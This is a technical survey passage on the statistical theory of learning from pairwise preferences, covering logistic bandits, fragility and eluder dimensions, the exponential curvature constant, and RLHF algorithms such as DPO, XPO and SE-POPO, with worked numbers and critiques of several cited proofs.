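The preference version of this example is trivial to solve, even though its eluder dimension is exponential. No parameter in the class gives any item a positive reward, so the reference x₀ is always a best item. A learner can compare x₀ with itself in every round and incur no regret.

An example must hide the best action to show that learning itself is hard. Dong, Ma and Van Roy built such examples in *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits* (2019), six years before the eluder bound, whose construction follows theirs. Their learner shows one action at a time, instead of comparing two, and sees a success or a failure. A success has probability σ(S⟨a, θ⟩), where a and θ are vectors of length at most 1 and S is written β in the paper. Regret is the expected number of successes lost, averaged over a prior distribution on θ.

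Dong and colleagues' hard case is a needle problem with features and a logistic link. Each of N actions is equally likely to be the best one. The best action succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/N, and every other action with probability at most 1/N. They prove that any learner's expected loss averages at least ¼ per round over the first N/2 − 1 rounds. With a million actions, this bound comes to about 125,000 lost successes.

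A success rate of 1 − 1/N requires a reward of about log N. For a million actions, the best one needs a reward of 13.8 and the others −13.8 or less. Rewards of ±r thus allow about e^r actions, and finding the best one takes about e^r/8 tries. The number of features needs to grow only in proportion to r, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of features. The exponential dependence on r is therefore real for these problems, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

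The exponential dependence is also real if we measure regret in reward. The logistic slope is never more than ¼, so losing some amount of success probability means losing at least four times as much reward. But the learner incurs this exponential regret only once, while finding the best action. It can then keep showing that action, so the example does not prove that the √T term of a regret bound must contain the exponential.

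### The fragility dimension

Dong and colleagues distinguish such problems from easier ones by their fragility dimension η, the size of the largest set of parameters θ₁, …, θ_M such that the best action for each parameter has a negative inner product with every other parameter in the set. An action that is best under one of these parameters therefore fails more than half the time under any other. In the needle problem above, every parameter belongs to the set and η equals the number of actions.

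How large η can be depends on how well the actions match the parameters. Let λ be the inner product between a parameter and its best action, minimized over parameters.

| Worst-case alignment λ | Largest possible fragility dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 | d + 1 |
| between 0 and 1 | exponential in d |
| 0 | unlimited, even with three features |

When λ is 1, every parameter has an action pointing in exactly the same direction as itself. The set then consists of vectors with pairwise negative inner products, so in d dimensions it can contain at most d + 1 vectors.

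The paper proves that, for any fixed λ below 1, no algorithm can have regret of at most f(λ)·p(d)·T^(1−ε) on all logistic bandits, for any function f, any polynomial p and any ε > 0. The proof uses a needle problem with exponentially many actions and sets T to about a quarter of the number of actions. Regret is still proportional to T at that point, and T is exponential in d.

The result assumes that λ is at least 0, so the best action succeeds at least half the time. Dong and colleagues conjecture that exponential dependence on the slope is inevitable if even the best action usually fails.

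### When Thompson sampling escapes

A steep link does not always slow learning. As S grows, good and bad actions become easier to tell apart, which should help the learner. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) supports this intuition with simulations. It studies the information ratio of Thompson sampling, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information gained about the best action. Bounding this ratio also bounds regret. With 100 random actions and parameters, up to 20 features and slopes from 0.1 to 100, the ratio never exceeded d/2, and Dong and Van Roy conjectured that this bound always holds. However, random actions are unlikely to form a needle problem, and the impossibility result rules out such a bound for arbitrary action sets.

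The intuition is correct when alignment is perfect, as when the actions and the parameters are the same set of unit vectors. For that case, Dong and colleagues state a regret bound of order d√(T log T) for Thompson sampling, which does not depend on S. For other action sets, they state a bound of order √(d · max(η, d) · T log T)/λ.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2024) identified gaps in both proofs. One inequality for steep links is supported only by a plot for a slope of 2. The regret argument combines the information ratio of ordinary Thompson sampling with a theorem about a modified version of the algorithm. The impossibility result uses neither step, so it is unaffected.

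For unit-length parameters that all appear among the actions, Gouverneur and colleagues give a new bound,

3d · √( T · log √(3 + 6ST/d) ).

With 26 features and a million rounds, doubling S from 20 to 40 raises this bound by only 2% but multiplies κ by nearly 500 million.

Their more general bound replaces d with d/λ and does not contain η, but it cannot hold for every λ below 1. A needle problem with N actions, where N is exponential in d, needs a slope only proportional to d and incurs regret of about N/8 over the first N/2 rounds, while the bound would allow only about √N times a power of d. The error is in taking a varying factor out of a variance as if it were constant. The same step occurs in the proof for perfect alignment, but there the error can be fixed, with a larger constant, by using the symmetry between actions and parameters.

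The aligned case also shows that a problem can have a large eluder dimension without being hard to learn. Let the actions be all unit vectors and the parameters all vectors of length S. These sets contain the sequence of surprises from the flat tail. The sequence's true parameter is shorter than S, but an extra feature that is zero for every action in the sequence can lengthen the parameter without changing the rewards. With 26 features and S = 20, the eluder dimension is above 5,600, yet the regret bound for Thompson sampling depends on S only logarithmically.

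Adding actions can turn a hard problem into an easy one. In an example with three features, Dong and colleagues arrange N actions in a ring so that the learner has to try almost all of them when the link is steep enough. Adding the N parameter vectors as actions reduces η from N to at most 4. The eluder dimension cannot reflect this improvement, because adding actions never makes it smaller.

Avoiding the exponential dependence depends on measuring regret in successes. At S = 20, an action with reward 10 succeeds 99.995% of the time, so showing it instead of the best action, with reward 20, loses almost no successes but adds 10 to the reward regret each round. A guarantee for success probabilities therefore does not give one for the reward regret used in preference-based bandits.

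The impossibility result also does not transfer directly to comparisons. Observing an action's success or failure is equivalent to comparing the action with a fixed item of reward 0, and the poor actions in a needle problem almost always lose to such an item. A learner that chooses both items can compare two poor actions, whose rewards differ only slightly, and the link is steep at small reward differences.

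## Can the choice of comparisons avoid the exponential cost?

A learner that chooses both items in a comparison can pick two whose rewards are close enough for the link to be steep. How much this saves depends on how much information a comparison gives at each reward difference.

### The information in one comparison

Under the logistic link, the first of two items wins with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is its reward minus the second item's. Let y be 1 if the first item wins and 0 if it loses. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to Δ is then y − p. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation can determine Δ. It equals p(1 − p), which is also σ'(Δ).

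With n comparisons, the information is nσ'(Δ). By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of Δ can have a standard error below 1/√(nσ'(Δ)), and maximum likelihood comes close to this limit when n is large. Reaching a standard error of ε therefore takes about 1/(σ'(Δ)ε²) comparisons.

| Reward difference Δ | Comparisons needed | With ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/ε² | 16 |
| 2 | 9.5/ε² | 38 |
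| 5 | 150/ε² | 600 |
| 10 | 22,000/ε² | 88,000 |

These are the numbers of comparisons needed to measure the size of a difference. Learning its sign takes few comparisons, and fewer as the difference grows. If the rewards differ by 1 or more, a majority vote over 30 comparisons picks the better item at least 95% of the time. A learner needs exponentially many comparisons only when it must know how large a large difference is.

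### One power of κ or two

At the largest difference B, the table's formula gives κ/ε² comparisons, but several guarantees grow with κ². The extra κ comes from how the proofs treat noise. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. After n comparisons, it bounds the gap between the observed win rate and p by about 1/√n, whatever p is. Dividing by the slope 1/κ gives a reward error of κ/√n, which falls to ε only when n reaches κ²/ε².

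The true standard deviation of the win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p(1 − p) is also the slope, it equals 1/κ at the difference B, and the error in reward is

κ · √(1/(κn)) = √(κ/n).

This falls to ε at n = κ/ε². In the flat tail of the link function, the noise shrinks along with the slope. With 10,000 comparisons at Δ = 5, the observed win rate has a standard deviation of 0.0008, which corresponds to 0.12 in reward. An analysis that bounds the noise by its value at a tie gives a standard deviation of 0.005, or 0.75 in reward.

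Variance-aware inequalities such as Bernstein's account for this effect. Their bounds include an extra error term of order 1/n in the win rate and therefore κ/n in the reward, which matters little once n is well above κ/ε. The bounds from likelihood-based analyses also contain only one power of κ, because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives an error in probability more weight near 0 or 1, where the noise is small, than near ½.

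Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a recent bound that pays for both powers. For linear rewards, their confidence interval for the reward difference of a pair with feature difference ψ has a half-width proportional to

κ · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where V adds up ψψᵀ over past comparisons. Halving κ would therefore cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of four. The matrix V also gives every comparison the same weight, although one at Δ = 10 carries 5,500 times less information than a tie. Their algorithm uses the interval as an exploration bonus. The practical version replaces the theoretical width with a rescaled constant, so κ plays no part in it.

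### Fixed and moving references

Suppose a learner wants to know which of two good answers is better, and the answers have rewards of 9 and 10. If it compares each only with a reference answer of reward 0, both win almost every time. Estimating the difference between their rewards with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 241,000 comparisons, versus about 20 if the learner compares the two answers with each other.

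This problem can affect any method with a fixed reference, including Wang, Liu and Jin's, which compares every trajectory with the same one. A learner can avoid it by replacing the reference with any answer that clearly beats it. If rewards span a range of 10 and each new reference is better than the last by at least 1, the learner makes at most ten replacements, and none of them requires measuring a large difference.

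A very good reference answer can be as uninformative as a poor one, because the slope of the link function depends only on the size of the reward gap. Comparing each of two bad answers with an excellent one therefore gives a learner little information for telling them apart.

### The hard logistic instance again

The logistic example with an exponential eluder dimension has this problem because all its comparisons involve the item x₀, which has reward 0, and almost all the actions have rewards far below 0. The version with S = 20 and overlaps of at most 0.1 has about 14,000 features and 41 million actions.

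Suppose that one of the alternative parameters θⱼ is true and the learner wants to find the action aⱼ that it favours. That action has reward 0. Any other action aₖ has reward −10(1 − ⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩), which lies between −11 and −9. Such an action beats x₀ at most once in about 8,000 comparisons, so the learner finds out very little until it happens to try aⱼ. But two ordinary actions differ from each other by only

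r(aₖ) − r(aₗ) = 10 · ( ⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩ − ⟨uⱼ, uₗ⟩ ),

which is at most 2 in size. The link is steep at such differences, and their values depend on the unknown direction uⱼ. Comparing ordinary actions with each other can therefore reveal the direction of the best action before the learner has tried it.

If the directions are random, two of them typically overlap by about 0.0085. Two ordinary actions then differ in reward by about 0.12, so the better one wins 53% of the time. Each comparison is weak evidence, but it bears on all 41 million candidates at once. A standard bound on the error of picking the most likely candidate gives an estimate of roughly 20,000 comparisons, compared with tens of millions if every comparison includes x₀.

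This derivation applies only to that instance and relies on the actions sharing features. If every action had its own feature, two ordinary actions would always tie, and comparing them would rule out only those two.

### A fixed reference for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, which is typically the language model before this stage of training. For a reward function r, the best policy gives answer y to question x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

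r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x) ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy to comparisons by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can fail to explore even when it keeps collecting new comparisons from its own policy. In an example with two answers, π_ref rarely produces the better one. With constant probability, DPO stays at least ⅛ below the best achievable value for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

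Their algorithm, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers drawn from π_ref and so pushes the policy towards other answers. In each round, it compares an answer from the current policy with one from π_ref. After T rounds, its error is at most of order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log|Π| / T ),

apart from logarithms. Here Π is the set of candidate policies, R_max is the reward bound, and V_max bounds the rewards that the policies imply. The coverability C_cov limits how much exploration the problem needs, like an eluder dimension. It is small if a single distribution over answers gives reasonable probability to everything that any candidate policy is likely to produce.

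The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows as e^(4R_max), which is 485 million at R_max = 5. Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it. They kept the second answer's source fixed because drawing both answers from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small.

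### SE-POPO: a reference that improves in stages

Chen and colleagues replaced the exponential with a polynomial by holding the source of the second answer fixed for a while and then improving it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works as follows:

1. Start with π_ref as the sampler, the policy that supplies the second answer.
2. For T rounds, compare an answer from the current policy with one from the sampler. After each round, choose the policy that maximises the log-likelihood of the comparisons plus a bonus proportional to its predicted win rate against the sampler.
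3. Mix the T policies with equal weights and make the mixture the new sampler.
4. Run this procedure ⌈R_max⌉ times and return the last mixture.

XPO uses optimistic estimates of rewards, while SE-POPO uses them for the probability of beating the sampler. Within each stage, the total loss in win probability is of order √(dT log|R|), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes for small β. This bound contains no κ because its derivation never converts probabilities into rewards. Chen and colleagues assume that the preference probability itself is linear in d features.

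The conversion to rewards is safe when the current answer y is at most 1 better than the sampler's answer y'. If y⋆ is the best answer, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y⋆ beats y') − P(y beats y') ].

To see why, note that y beats y' at most 73% of the time. If y⋆ beats y' more than 80% of the time, the probabilities that y⋆ and y beat y' differ by at least 0.05, while the rewards of y⋆ and y differ by at most R_max. If y beats y' less than 45% of the time, the probabilities again differ by at least 0.05, because y⋆ wins at least half of its comparisons. In the remaining case, the reward differences between y⋆ and y' and between y and y' both lie between −½ and 1½, where the link is steep.

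The first stage can use a poor sampler, because the learner only needs to improve on it by about 1. Suppose the sampler's answers are at most R_max below the best. If an answer from the new policy is more than R_max − 1 below the best, it is at most 1 better than the sampler's, so the inequality applies. Such answers lose a noticeable amount of win probability, so the bound for the stage implies that they are rare. Each stage therefore brings nearly all answers 1 closer to the best. After about R_max stages, the sampler is within 1 of the best for nearly all questions, and the inequality converts the final stage's loss in win probability into a loss in reward.

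Each stage can fail with a probability of order R_max · √(d/T). Over R_max stages, these probabilities add up to R_max² · √(d/T), and a failure costs at most R_max in reward. The final error is therefore of order R_max³ · √(d/T), again apart from log|R| and other logarithms. Each stage needs d · R_max⁶/ε² comparisons, and the whole algorithm needs

d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε².

At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, compared with 22,600 for κ² and 150 for κ. If we ignore constants, R_max⁷ falls below κ² only when R_max exceeds about 6.6, and below κ only when it exceeds about 21.5.

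The guarantee could also still depend exponentially on R_max through d, which measures the complexity of the preference class. Linear rewards don't make Bradley–Terry probabilities linear in the same features. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to other classes with a coefficient that compares each new error in predicted win probability with the squared errors on earlier comparisons. This coefficient is also defined on preference probabilities, and the known general bound on their eluder dimension is of order dρ². The guarantee is therefore polynomial in R_max only when the complexity of the preference class doesn't grow exponentially with R_max.

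### Experiments with moving samplers

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using preferences from another model. The table shows the results after the third iteration. The first two columns use the same preference model as training. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are public tests with a different judge, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

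| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO scores highest in every column, though its win rate is well under one percentage point above XPO's. The comparison doesn't test the moving sampler, because all three implementations drew both answers from the latest policy and differed only in the exploration bonus. The bonus sizes for XPO and SE-POPO were also chosen by AlpacaEval performance, which may favour both methods over DPO on that test.

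A separate experiment does compare two sources for the second answer in DPO, the latest policy and the initial one. It measured win rates against the initial model.

| Second answer from | Win rate, iteration 2 | Win rate, iteration 3 | Average reward, iteration 2 | Average reward, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 87.0% | 91.2% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| Initial policy | 86.8% | 89.4% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

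(The paper prints the two rewards for iteration 3 the other way round, which contradicts both its discussion and its main results for DPO.)

After the third iteration, the two versions differ by only 1.8 points in win rate but by 2.6 in average reward. This is as expected from saturation, since further improvement barely changes the win rate once a policy beats the initial model about 90% of the time. Comparisons with the initial model then provide little information for training and are a poor measure of progress.

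### Greedy sampling under KL regularisation

A KL penalty can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a learner that fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, then draws one answer from the policy that would be optimal for that function and the other from the reference policy. The penalty has weight 1/η, so η corresponds to 1/β, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every candidate policy then gives each answer between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy, so the learner continues to sample an answer even if it currently underestimates that answer's reward.

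Regret in this setting includes the KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the proof bounds it by

4η · e^(2η+1) · log(N_R · T/δ) · d_BT,

where N_R is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The dimension d_BT measures reward differences. It adds up squared disagreements on new pairs, each divided by the accumulated squared disagreement on earlier pairs and capped at 1. The bound grows only logarithmically in T because the loss in the penalised objective is quadratic in the reward error, whereas ordinary regret is linear in it.

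The analysis absorbs κ into a constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, the slope is at least 1/(2e), and the proof multiplies squared errors in probability by 2e to get squared errors in reward. It should multiply by (2e)² = 4e² ≈ 30, but this changes only the constant. If rewards ranged from 0 to B, κ² would reappear in the same argument, and e^(2η) would become e^(2ηB).

The remaining exponential is large at common settings. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, which corresponds to η = 10. At that value, e^(2η) is 485 million, even for rewards between 0 and 1. In simulations with six answers and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. The simulations also tested other values of η, but only up to 3.

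*When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes the dimension from such bounds but keeps e^(2η). Its proof for direct reward feedback shows how:

1. The loss in round t is at most η times the expected squared error of the estimated reward, under a policy between the learned one and the optimal one.
2. The average squared error under the policies of earlier rounds is of order 1/t, apart from logarithms.
3. The probabilities that two candidate policies give the same answer differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), so the error in step 1 is of order e^(2η)/t.
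4. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives log T.

The bound no longer depends on the eluder dimension, because all candidate policies overlap. In the paper, greedy sampling has the better guarantee under strong regularisation. Under weak regularisation, the overlap is small and explicit optimism has the better guarantee.

Logarithmic rates are also possible with penalties other than KL. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* proves a regret bound of order η · d⁴ · (log T)²/C_min for any strongly convex penalty, where C_min measures how well the answers' features cover all directions. The paper assumes a positive lower bound on the link's slope, but the regret bound as written doesn't show how regret depends on it.

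### Drawing both answers from the current policy

On-policy learning draws both answers from the current policy, so the reference improves automatically. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO run in batches. Its policies have probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩), with θ of length at most R.

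The coverage coefficient C(r) is the largest factor by which the variance of features under the target policy, in any direction, can exceed their variance under a policy at distance r from the target. C(r) is at most e^(2r), so moving the policy closer to the target can make the next batch much more informative.

A learner restricted to comparisons from the initial policy needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to bring the parameters within ε of the target. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε). With C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and further logarithms, the restricted learner needs about a million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 46,000.

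These figures leave out the curvature constant. Reward differences can reach 2βR in this model (the paper writes γ for β), and the batch size in the theorem contains e^(4βR), which is about κ². Kim and colleagues treat this factor as constant by assuming β is of order 1/R, so that rewards stay bounded as R grows. They acknowledge that κ² returns without this assumption. The factor is 55 at βR = 1 and 485 million at βR = 5.

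They also propose a method that reaches the target accuracy in two rounds, with about dR²/ε² comparisons and no dependence on coverage. Half of the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance so that the data cover the features of every possible answer. This result also assumes that β is of order 1/R. The design depends only on the features, not on the size of the reward differences.

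The factor κ² may be much larger than necessary for on-policy comparisons, because the proof applies the smallest slope to every pair. Once a policy concentrates on good answers, two answers drawn from it usually have similar rewards, and the link is steep at small reward differences.

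## Is learning from preferences harder than learning from rewards?

A learner that relies on human feedback needs to make runs in the environment and ask people questions. With ordinary rewards, every run returns its own feedback, so the amount of feedback matches the number of runs. With preferences, the number of questions and the number of runs can differ greatly, because the learner can make many runs without asking anyone about them. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from preferences need not take any more runs than learning from rewards.

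### From comparisons to reward labels

Their preference-to-reward interface stands between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm makes runs and asks for the reward of each trajectory, as if rewards were observable. The interface supplies the answers:

1. Before learning starts, run a random policy once and keep the trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference. The confidence set contains every function in R.
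2. When the algorithm asks about a trajectory τ, check how much the functions in the confidence set disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If their values span less than 2ε₀, return the value of any one of them without asking the person.
3. Otherwise, ask for m comparisons of τ with τ₀. Return the reward difference whose predicted win rate is closest to the observed one.
4. Drop every function whose squared errors on the labels from step 3 sum to more than ε₀²/4.

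The labels are rewards lowered by the constant r(τ₀), which does not change which policy is best.

The eluder dimension limits how often step 3 occurs. Each function in the confidence set is within ε₀/2 of the collected labels, measured by the root of the summed squared errors, so any two are within ε₀ of each other on the labeled trajectories. If two functions differ by 2ε₀ or more on τ, then τ is ε₀-independent of those trajectories with respect to the shifted reward class R̄. The interface therefore collects labels for at most d trajectories, where d is the eluder dimension of R̄ at tolerance ε₀.

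The d labels together must not rule out the true reward function, so each label may be wrong by only about ε₀/(2√d). Inverting the link can multiply an error in the win rate by 1/α, where α is the link's smallest slope. By Hoeffding's inequality, m must therefore be of order d/(α²ε₀²), up to logarithms. One factor of d in the total comes from the number of trajectories and the other from the precision each label needs.

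The labels are still slightly wrong, so the algorithm must tolerate errors. Suppose it finds an ε-optimal policy in C runs even if every reward is off by as much as g. With ε₀ = g/2, Wang and colleagues prove that it still needs only C runs, plus a number of human queries of order

d² / (α²g²),

again up to logarithms.

### Which cost goes up

The answer "no harder" refers to the number of runs in the environment, but the number of human queries contains 1/α², which equals κ². The table shows the size of κ² for comparisons of whole trajectories under the logistic link, when each of H steps can earn a reward between 0 and 1. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

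| H | 1/α² | Queries for d = 10 and g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 260,000 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10¹² |

A language model can produce an answer with far less effort than a person needs to judge one, so the number of human judgments is what matters. These figures are upper bounds, and they partly reflect the fixed reference and an analysis that introduces a factor of κ².

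Wang and colleagues also stress that the number of queries does not scale with the number of runs, but this depends on the algorithm's error tolerance g. They show how to make any algorithm robust, but only to errors of order 1/C, and the query bound then grows as C². Algorithms for small tasks with S states and A actions do better because they tolerate errors of order ε/H. One such algorithm, UCBVI-BF, needs about H³SA/ε² runs. If people compare single steps, the interface needs about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) queries, or SA/(α²H) per run. With 100 state-action pairs and ten steps, this is 260 queries per run.

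To reduce the number of queries, Wang and colleagues build comparisons directly into an optimistic algorithm that fits rewards and transitions by maximum likelihood. In their example with trajectory comparisons, the number of queries then grows linearly with the dimension instead of cubically. But this algorithm makes a new run for every comparison, so the bound on runs gains a term of order

H² · d · log|R| / (α²ε²).

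The claim that the number of runs is basically unchanged holds only if one treats α as a constant. The number of runs does not depend on κ because the interface can query the same trajectory many times.

### Equal rates with different constants

Other papers compare how fast learning proceeds from preferences and from rewards. For bandits, Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are statistically as efficient as rewards, with κ appearing only in a lower-order term. Papers that reach similar conclusions for tasks with many steps often treat the link function as fixed.

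Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that observe one noisy total per run. Their algorithm fits the rewards of single steps and the values of future steps together. It favours optimistic values and penalises errors in the predicted totals, as well as inconsistencies between the values of successive steps. To collect data, it follows the current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards, for every h from 1 to H. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and d parameters describe the function classes, it needs a number of runs of order

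C_cov · d · H³ / ε².

Here C_cov is coverability, as in the bound for XPO, but measured over states and actions at each step. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a learner that fits the rewards first and explores afterwards can get stuck where it collects no useful data, however many runs it makes.

For preferences, the logistic loss replaces the squared error of the totals, and each run is compared with one from the reference policy. The rate stays the same up to a constant that depends on the scale β in the preference probability σ(β(R(τ) − R(τ'))). The inverse slope of this probability at a reward difference of 1 is (e^β + 2 + e^(−β))/β, which is about 30 at β = 5 and 2,200 at β = 10. The rates for preferences and rewards are therefore equivalent for a fixed β, but no single constant works for every β, which measures how decisive people are.

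In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, introduce the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension. This complexity measure accounts for two features of preference feedback at once: it concerns whole episodes, and it compares two of them. In a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, the dimension is of order dH. The regret of their algorithm, which learns action values from trajectory comparisons, is then of order

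dH√T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ),

up to logarithms. Here κ appears to stand for the smallest slope, so 1/κ is the curvature constant of the other bounds. At H = 10, H^(3/2) is about 32, while the curvature constant for total rewards between 0 and 10 is 22,000. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the constant is 5.1 and the horizon factor is the larger one. Mao and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numeric rewards. Their bound supports this for the dependence on d and T, but the link constant multiplies the leading term.

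The link constant also matters in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. The algorithm keeps a posterior distribution over value functions, which predict the future reward of each action, and updates it by comparing runs of a new policy with runs of an older one. The regret, averaged over the prior, is of order √T, with further factors for the horizon, the Bellman eluder dimension and the bracketing number.

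The paper assumes that the link's slope lies between 1/κ and 1/κ̄ for all reward differences from −H to H. The regret grows polynomially with κ but only logarithmically with κ̄, so flat parts of the link increase regret much more than steep parts do. For the logistic link, the paper sets both constants to 2, which would make the slope ½ everywhere. The logistic slope never exceeds ¼ and is smallest at ±H, so κ̄ should be 4 and κ should be e^H + 2 + e^(−H). At H = 10, this correction raises κ from 2 to about 22,000.

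### Dueling feedback and the lost constant

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes learning from preferences as substantially more challenging than learning from a reward for every action, because a single binary comparison has to summarise a whole episode. The paper still proves sublinear regret for a standard family of kernels. The difficulty it describes combines four limitations, any of which can occur without the others: comparisons hide the level of the rewards, they saturate, each answer carries at most one bit, and feedback comes once per trajectory instead of once per step.

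Learning from preferences, which don't show the absolute level of the reward, is barely harder than learning from rewards when the rewards are linear or kernel functions. For other classes, the missing level can make learning harder for any algorithm, as in the offset-and-bump example, where a learner could use the level to identify the best answer.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) compares cardinal and dueling feedback when a person's hidden state affects their judgement. For example, someone reading a long answer may become confused or amused, which changes how they judge the rest. With cardinal feedback, the person labels one trajectory, for instance as good or bad. With dueling feedback, they compare two trajectories, and the learner is scored on the average shortfall of both.

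Kausik and colleagues prove that an algorithm for cardinal feedback, if it works as intended, always fails to learn from preferences when it treats a pair of policies as a single option whose reward is the difference between the two. The algorithm maximizes this difference, so it pairs the best policy with the worst one. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the learner loses ½ in every round forever.

Their alternative modifies an optimistic algorithm from the inside:

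1. Keep every policy that is optimal under at least one model in the confidence set.
2. Among these, run the two policies whose reward difference is most uncertain.

Each policy that the learner runs is optimal under some surviving model, so its true loss is at most the amount by which the surviving models disagree about how it compares with the best policy. The best policy is also a candidate, so the models disagree at least as much about the pair the learner chooses, and comparing that pair reduces their disagreement. The method generalises an algorithm from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), which achieves regret of order √T from binary comparisons of trajectories under a generalized linear model.

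Kausik and colleagues then derive the same form of regret bound for dueling feedback as for cardinal feedback. They use the lemma that, for any class F, the eluder dimension of the difference class at tolerance ε is at most 9 · dim_E(F, ε/2). This lemma is false in general, since in the offset-and-bump example the dimension is at most 3 for rewards but at least n − 1 for differences. Two reward functions can give the same reward difference for a pair of trajectories even when one function's rewards are higher by the same amount on both. Being close on the differences for earlier pairs therefore does not imply being close on the rewards of the trajectories in them.

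The resulting regret bound also fails on that example, since it would give about √T, up to logarithms, where comparisons require T^(2/3). The reduction is sound, and using the dimension of the difference class directly makes the bound valid. This substitution changes little for linear rewards.

### Saturation

The bandit result of Ben Yahmed and colleagues shows that saturation need not affect the leading term of the regret when every option has a fixed reward. Saturation does more harm when outcomes are random, because the learner may have to know the size of a large reward difference.

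Suppose a safe action always leads to a middle outcome with reward 0, while a gamble leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. The worst outcome has reward −10, and the best has either 10.5 or 9.5. The gamble earns 0.25 on average in the first case and −0.25 in the second, so the learner needs to tell the cases apart. (Totals on this scale arise if the three outcomes go on to pay about 1, ½ and 0 per step for twenty steps.)

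If the learner observes rewards with noise of standard deviation 1, about a dozen observations of the best outcome are enough to tell the two cases apart. If it sees only comparisons, the most informative one is between the best and middle outcomes, since no outcome lies between them that could serve as a better reference. In 100,000 such comparisons, the middle outcome wins about three times in the first case and seven times in the second.

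More generally, a learner with T comparisons cannot detect an error in the best reward much smaller than √(κ/T), where κ is the inverse slope at a difference of 10. Choosing the wrong action adds half that error to the regret in every round, so the worst-case regret is at least of order √(κT) once T is well above κ. With noisy rewards, the same argument gives only √T. Some exponential dependence in the leading term is therefore necessary when people compare trajectories with random outcomes and the learner aims to maximize the average reward. The example does not rule out a smaller power than the one in Mao and colleagues' bound.

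How large the lower-order term must be for options with definite rewards is still an open question. The needle problems of Dong and colleagues do not settle it, because the learner in them cannot choose both items in a comparison.

### One bit per query

A comparison gives the learner a single bit, but noise also limits how much information a real-valued reward contains. Near a tie, estimating a reward difference with standard error ε takes 4/ε² comparisons under the logistic link. If the learner instead observes both rewards with independent noise of standard deviation 1, it needs 2/ε² pairs of observations, half as many.

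Learning from preferences can be arbitrarily harder than learning from rewards when the rewards are nearly free of noise. For linear rewards, d exact observations in independent directions determine all d parameters, whereas comparisons with random outcomes leave an error that shrinks only as the inverse square root of their number. In this sense, exact scores computed by a program are much more informative than a person's comparisons of answers.

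Many rewards, like binary preferences, are single bits, such as whether a game was won. Chen, Zhong and colleagues analyse both binary labels on single trajectories and binary comparisons of two trajectories. They assume a finite eluder dimension in both cases, for functions of one trajectory in the first and of two in the second.

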